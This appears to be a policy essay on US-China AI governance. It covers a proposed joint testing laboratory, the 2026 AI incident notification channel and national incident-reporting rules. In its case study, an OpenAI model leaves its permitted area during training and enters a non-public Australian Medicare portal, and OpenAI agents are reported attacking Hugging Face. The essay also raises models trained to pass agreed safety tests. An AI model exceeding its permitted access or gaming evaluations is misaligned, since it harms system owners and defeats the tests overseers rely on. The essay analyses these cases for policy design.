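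The best reason to build a joint laboratory may be to test its own security. The two countries can test open-weight models at home, and companies would not yet trust the laboratory with closed ones. But American and Chinese engineers could load an old model into a sealed system and spend a year trying to steal it or fake its results. Each side would then know how far to trust the system, without risking anything valuable. IIASA's computers worried Washington, which suggests keeping the laboratory's computers too small to train a frontier model.

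*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Those tools would have to do more than check a test score. One proposed kind of hardware could record which evaluations a developer ran during training, and when. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that such hardware would provide no information about data centres where it is not installed, and a race could continue there in secret.

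### Too little secrecy or too much?

Critics of cooperation worry about undeserved credibility as well as stolen models. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see China's diplomacy on AI rules as a threat to American leadership. Joint testing could serve that diplomacy by making a Chinese institute look like the equal of its American counterpart, whatever the quality of its work. It could also make a false result more credible, since a company might train its model to pass the agreed test and then advertise that both governments consider it safe.

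In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong writes that Beijing sees an evaluation system built around closed American models as inseparable from the interests of the companies that own them. Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that no outsider can check. Dong argues against waiting for trust, and points out that Cold War arms control relied on monitoring instead.

The institutes can limit the risk of false credit by publishing exactly what they tested and refusing to issue a joint certificate. A statement that a named model solved 40 of 100 listed tasks is much harder to misuse than one that calls it safe. Each government should also keep running its own private tests, so that a model trained for the shared test would still be tested on questions it was not trained on.

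Others think that governments and companies already keep too much secret. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges American companies to publish how computing power, data and model design affect capability. It argues that most leading companies in both countries probably know the general relationships anyway, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance. The argument is convincing for general measurements, but it does not extend to a list of questions about pathogens or an unfixed flaw in a model's safeguards.

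The two countries also have less to give away as the gap between their models narrows. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year, though such scores cover only released models.

A leader has also helped its rival on purpose. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too, and the idea was simple enough to explain without revealing how a bomb worked. ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) makes a similar case for joint safety research and joint attempts to break models' safeguards, and says neither requires the United States and China to have the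 same laws.

Some American supporters of talks see them as a way to learn about Chinese AI. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that dialogue lets Washington see China's successes and failures. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that she asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to begin joint testing with an open-weight model and harmless questions.

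## How would the American and Chinese AI incident channel work?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other when something goes wrong with an AI model, though they have not yet tested one together. Most public information about this incident channel comes from one sentence in each government's statement and a few remarks by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary.

### From Geneva to Washington

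The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese foreign ministry said its side had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. No second round followed under President Biden.

Chow reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch new talks on AI safety. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of that summit. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but Washington presented a package of deals and Beijing presented a doctrine. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". The AI texts have some of the same ambiguity.

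The incident channel began as an American proposal. On 20 September, after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI and placed them under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). However, the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva.

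The leaders' public remarks gave little sign of an agreement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump posted on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said that China wanted the same. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue and the incident channel.

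### Two versions of one agreement

China published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they differ in small ways:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | Already established | Agreed, to be established |
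| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", a term the Chinese text does not use. This difference is harmless as long as the term is only the Trump administration's name for all AI. But the term's older meaning is a machine far more capable than any person, and an official who read it that way could decide that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was not an "SI incident" and needed no warning.

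Neither sentence about the channel mentions national security, which was part of Bessent's proposal. The channel may therefore cover more than he first suggested, or the negotiators may have put off deciding its scope.

At the same summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and communicating during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. The memorandum matters for AI because an agent that broke into a military network would look like a hostile hacker to the officers who found it. Those officers would probably use a military line, while the officials who knew it was an accident would use the AI channel. Unless someone connects the two channels, different offices of the same government could receive an accusation and an apology about the same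 event.

When asked on 28 September whether China's dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This put AI evaluation on the American agenda for the talks, alongside the warning line. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary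 of the Treasury's text, adds that each country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models.

China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing before release, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out, so Beijing has not publicly promised to discuss it, though Washington expects to.

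Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should make sure AI stays under human control. The account mentions neither the incident channel nor testing.

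BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a bigger result, an agreement to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The Chinese account does not include that phrase. Unless one of the governments publishes it in its own text, it is safer to treat the phrase as a journalist's description than as a commitment.

The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese text says AI must remain under human control but does not mention military decisions.

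It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it. Either government could count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as that exchange, since China's commerce ministry had already counted part of a trade negotiation as the first dialogue. By that count, the exchange took place on time, though specialists from the two countries may not have met. The leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

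### Four blanks to fill

EconoTimes found that public documents do not specify who will staff the channel, which incidents it covers or what a government should do when it receives an alert. The only guidance on how soon to send an alert is the word "promptly".

**Staff.** So far, trade negotiators are in charge of the channel. This helps because Bessent and He meet often and both want their other business to go well. But a tariff dispute could stop communication through the channel, and in September the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months. Trade officials also don't monitor server logs around the clock. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in Washington and the national computer emergency response team in Beijing already do, so they would be more natural choices to send and receive a first notice, with diplomats copied in.

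An earlier attempt suggests that naming the staff is easier than keeping the two governments talking. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and that a hotline would handle problems with those requests. Officials set up the hotline and held several rounds of talks, but the talks stopped after 2017 as relations worsened.

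**Threshold.** Bessent has used two tests for reporting, an effect on national security in September and a "serious" incident in November. Both let the government that has a reason to keep quiet decide whether to report, as the nuclear accident rules did. A factual trigger would be harder to avoid. For example, each country could promise to notify the other whenever an AI agent run by one of its companies enters a computer system in the other country without permission. Officials would not have to decide how serious the intrusion was before reporting it.

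Even if the channel carried a lot of trivial notices, they would give the staff practice, which Kelly and colleagues want. Their title calls for "a habit of talking" before the first crisis.

An AI agent can do damage in minutes, but a company may need weeks to work out why it did. The channel could therefore set two deadlines. A short notice would be due within hours of discovery and would need to include only the fact that something had happened and where. An explanation would follow in days or weeks.

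Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China lack a shared understanding of how to respond to an incident, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. At a minimum, the country receiving a notice could promise to acknowledge it, pass it to whoever runs the affected system and keep the logs. A promise not to retaliate while the two sides exchange information would be more useful, but no government is likely to make one without a time limit.

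Chinese and American specialists have suggested ways to start. Sun Chenghao's list, which covers contacts, procedures and an incident classification, would supply most of the missing details. The nuclear command scenario that security experts from both countries raised in September helps decide who must be reachable at once, but a channel designed only for that scenario might never be used. Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even those.

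Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different order to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Governments would start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check one another's promises, and only then set up a global alert system. The United States and China have begun with his last step. That seems defensible, since a warning requires less trust than a ban, but it means nobody has yet built a way to check whether a warning is true.

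### Who would tell the government?

A government can pass on only the incidents it knows about, and private companies run most of the models. The channel therefore depends on domestic reporting rules, which legislators and regulators wrote for other purposes.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. State officials may pass these reports to the federal government but do not have to. In Europe, the AI Act requires the makers of models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days for these reports.

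China's shortest reporting deadline applies to cybersecurity incidents in general. Under measures in force since November 2025, network operators must report serious incidents, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information, to the authorities within hours. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services also require providers to act on illegal content and report it.

The OECD, whose members include the United States but not China, published a common format for describing AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 items, seven of them compulsory, cover details such as the harm, the people affected, the industry and the model, but no authority enforces its use.

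| Rule | Who tells whom | Trigger | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California law | Developer tells the state | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophe; a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | Developer tells the EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
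| Chinese cybersecurity measures | Operator of the affected network tells the authorities | Incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators |
| Chinese generative AI rules | Provider tells the authorities | Illegal content | No fixed number of hours |
| OECD format | Anyone who adopts it | Harm to which AI led, directly or indirectly; "hazards" that could plausibly lead to harm | None |
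| AI incident channel | One government tells the other | "Serious incidents" involving its models, according to Bessent | "Promptly" |

The rules also differ in who must report. California and the EU rely on the developer, who knows what the model did, while China's cybersecurity measures rely on the victim, who knows what was damaged. Suppose an American company's agent damages a large Chinese network. The Chinese operator has at most four hours to tell its authorities, while the American company may have 15 days to tell California, or no duty to report if nobody is hurt. For two weeks or more, the Chinese government could know that someone had attacked from American servers while the American government had no explanation to offer.

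The Chinese measures do not appear to require a developer to report harm that its AI agent does to someone else's computers abroad. If a Chinese agent damaged an American network, Beijing might therefore first learn of it from an American complaint.

A shared format would help with translation, since each side would know which field held the time, the model and the harm. The OECD's items are a reasonable starting point, though many suit a researcher building a database better than a duty officer. An urgent notice needs perhaps six of them, plus details that matter little in a database, such as the internet addresses the agent used and whether it is still running.

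### A portal in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had no evidence the model had reached records tied to individual patients or clients. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

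The breach happened in June and the news came in September, so the delay was at least nine weeks, about four times the longest deadline in the table. But the deadlines for developers run from the day a company discovers an incident, or the model's part in it. If OpenAI understood in June what its model had done, it kept quiet for most of the summer. If it found out in a later review of old logs, the main failure was in its monitoring, and no reporting deadline would have helped. A reporting rule should therefore make the company state the dates of the incident and of its discovery.

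Probably none of the rules would have produced a warning. Nobody died or was injured and there was no catastrophe, so California's law probably did not require a report. The European code covers cyberattacks, but officials could dispute whether this one was serious and whether an internal model counted. Any report would also have gone to Brussels, not Canberra. A rule like China's would have depended on the portal's operator noticing the intrusion. In the OECD's terms, the event might be a hazard rather than an incident, since it is unclear whether it harmed anyone.

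The simplest explanation for why nobody told Australia is that no rule clearly gave anyone that job. Australia is a close American ally and a member of the International Network, so distrust between governments does not explain it. An American–Chinese channel would have the same gap in its rules, and the two governments also distrust each other.

### If the portal had been Chinese

Imagine that the same model had entered a statistics service run by China's health insurance administration. Chinese investigators who noticed would have seen an automated visitor, coming from servers linked to an American company, working its way into a government system that holds health data. Some would have suspected American intelligence. A notice from Washington in June could have said:

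- An AI model run by an American company entered non-public parts of your statistics service during a training exercise. It did so on these dates, from these addresses.
- The company has found no evidence so far that the model opened individual patients' records.
- The company has stopped the exercise and is checking whether the model kept any passwords or data.
- We do not yet know why the model left its permitted area, or whether it entered other systems.
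- Please keep your logs and tell us which records you think it reached. This officer will answer at any hour, and we will write again within five days.

The first two points use only what OpenAI later told the public about the Australian case. The third assumes that the company had acted quickly. The notice includes no details about how the model works or how capable it is, except that it got in.

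If the same message had arrived in September, Chinese investigators might already have spent three months building a case against an American agency, and "it was an accident" would have sounded like an excuse. Even an honest late notice would have left Beijing wondering what else Washington had known since June.

Under Bessent's September wording, an American official could also have decided not to send the notice, because a few pages of unpublished health statistics are hard to call a threat to national security. A Chinese official would probably see any American intrusion into a state database as such a threat. A factual trigger would have required the notice regardless of which official was right.

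### False alarms

The channel could fill up with mistaken complaints, depending on who sends the first message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese defenders investigate 1,000 serious intrusions a year and that runaway American agents cause 10 of them. The defenders' test correctly flags 90% of the intrusions caused by these agents and wrongly flags 5% of the others. They would flag 9 real cases and about 50 false ones, so roughly five in six of their complaints to Washington would be wrong.

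A company that can read its own agent's logs has much less difficulty, because it can see which addresses the agent contacted. This is a good reason for the developer's country to send the warnings, as Bessent's wording implies it would. The victim's country should still be able to ask "is this yours?", but staff should keep that question separate from any accusation.

A wrong warning also does limited damage if the receiving government can check the named system, find nothing and say so. False alarms become dangerous when a government acts before it checks, so the rule about the receiver's response matters as much as the threshold.

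### Whose model was it?

Attribution is harder, partly because "its models" is ambiguous. An American criminal might run a Chinese open-weight model on a rented server in a third country. The model's developer could not see what the criminal did with it, so Beijing would have nothing to report. A model's country of origin can also mislead investigators. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, safeguards on closed American models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to use them in its defence, as its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council. The company used an open Chinese model instead. An investigator who found traces of that model in Hugging Face's systems could have blamed the wrong country.

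Assigning the duty to the country of whoever ran the agent would be more practical, since that person or company holds the logs. This would cover the most capable closed models, which companies run on their own or rented servers. It would miss criminals and spies, who don't report themselves, so the governments would need to handle those cases through their ordinary police and diplomatic contacts.

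A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The usual reply is that the other side can check details in the notice, such as times and addresses, and that few rivals would believe the same excuse twice. This is only partly reassuring, because a skilled agency could forge convincing logs. But the victim would still be better off with the notice, since it would know which system to close whether or not it believed the explanation.

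### Admitting a weakness

The most serious objection is that governments will not send bad news to a rival. A warning can reveal what an unreleased model can do, as it might have in the Medicare case, where the model was still in training or evaluation. It can also embarrass a leading company, give the other side material for propaganda, and may lead to a demand to switch the model off.

Negotiators can reduce some of these drawbacks by keeping the first notice short, agreeing in writing that sending a notice is not an admission of fault, and keeping the exchanges confidential, as the American and Soviet navies did with their yearly reviews. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, so competitors and journalists can't use that law to obtain a company's report.

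What remains is a fairly simple calculation. Let $C$ be the cost of owning up now, $K$ the cost if the other side discovers the incident after a period of silence, and $p$ the chance that it does. Leaving aside any harm the warning would prevent, a government does better to warn if

$$C < pK$$

or, in other words, if $p$ is greater than $C/K$. If discovery after silence would cost four times as much as owning up, a government should warn whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%.

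This helps to explain why a quiet intrusion into a statistics portal is the hardest kind of case. The victim may never notice, so $p$ looks small. Better logging by government system operators would raise it. Rules requiring companies to report incidents to a regulator would also raise it, because a reported incident is much more likely to become public later. Frequent minor notices would lower $C$, since reports of stray agents become less embarrassing as they become routine.
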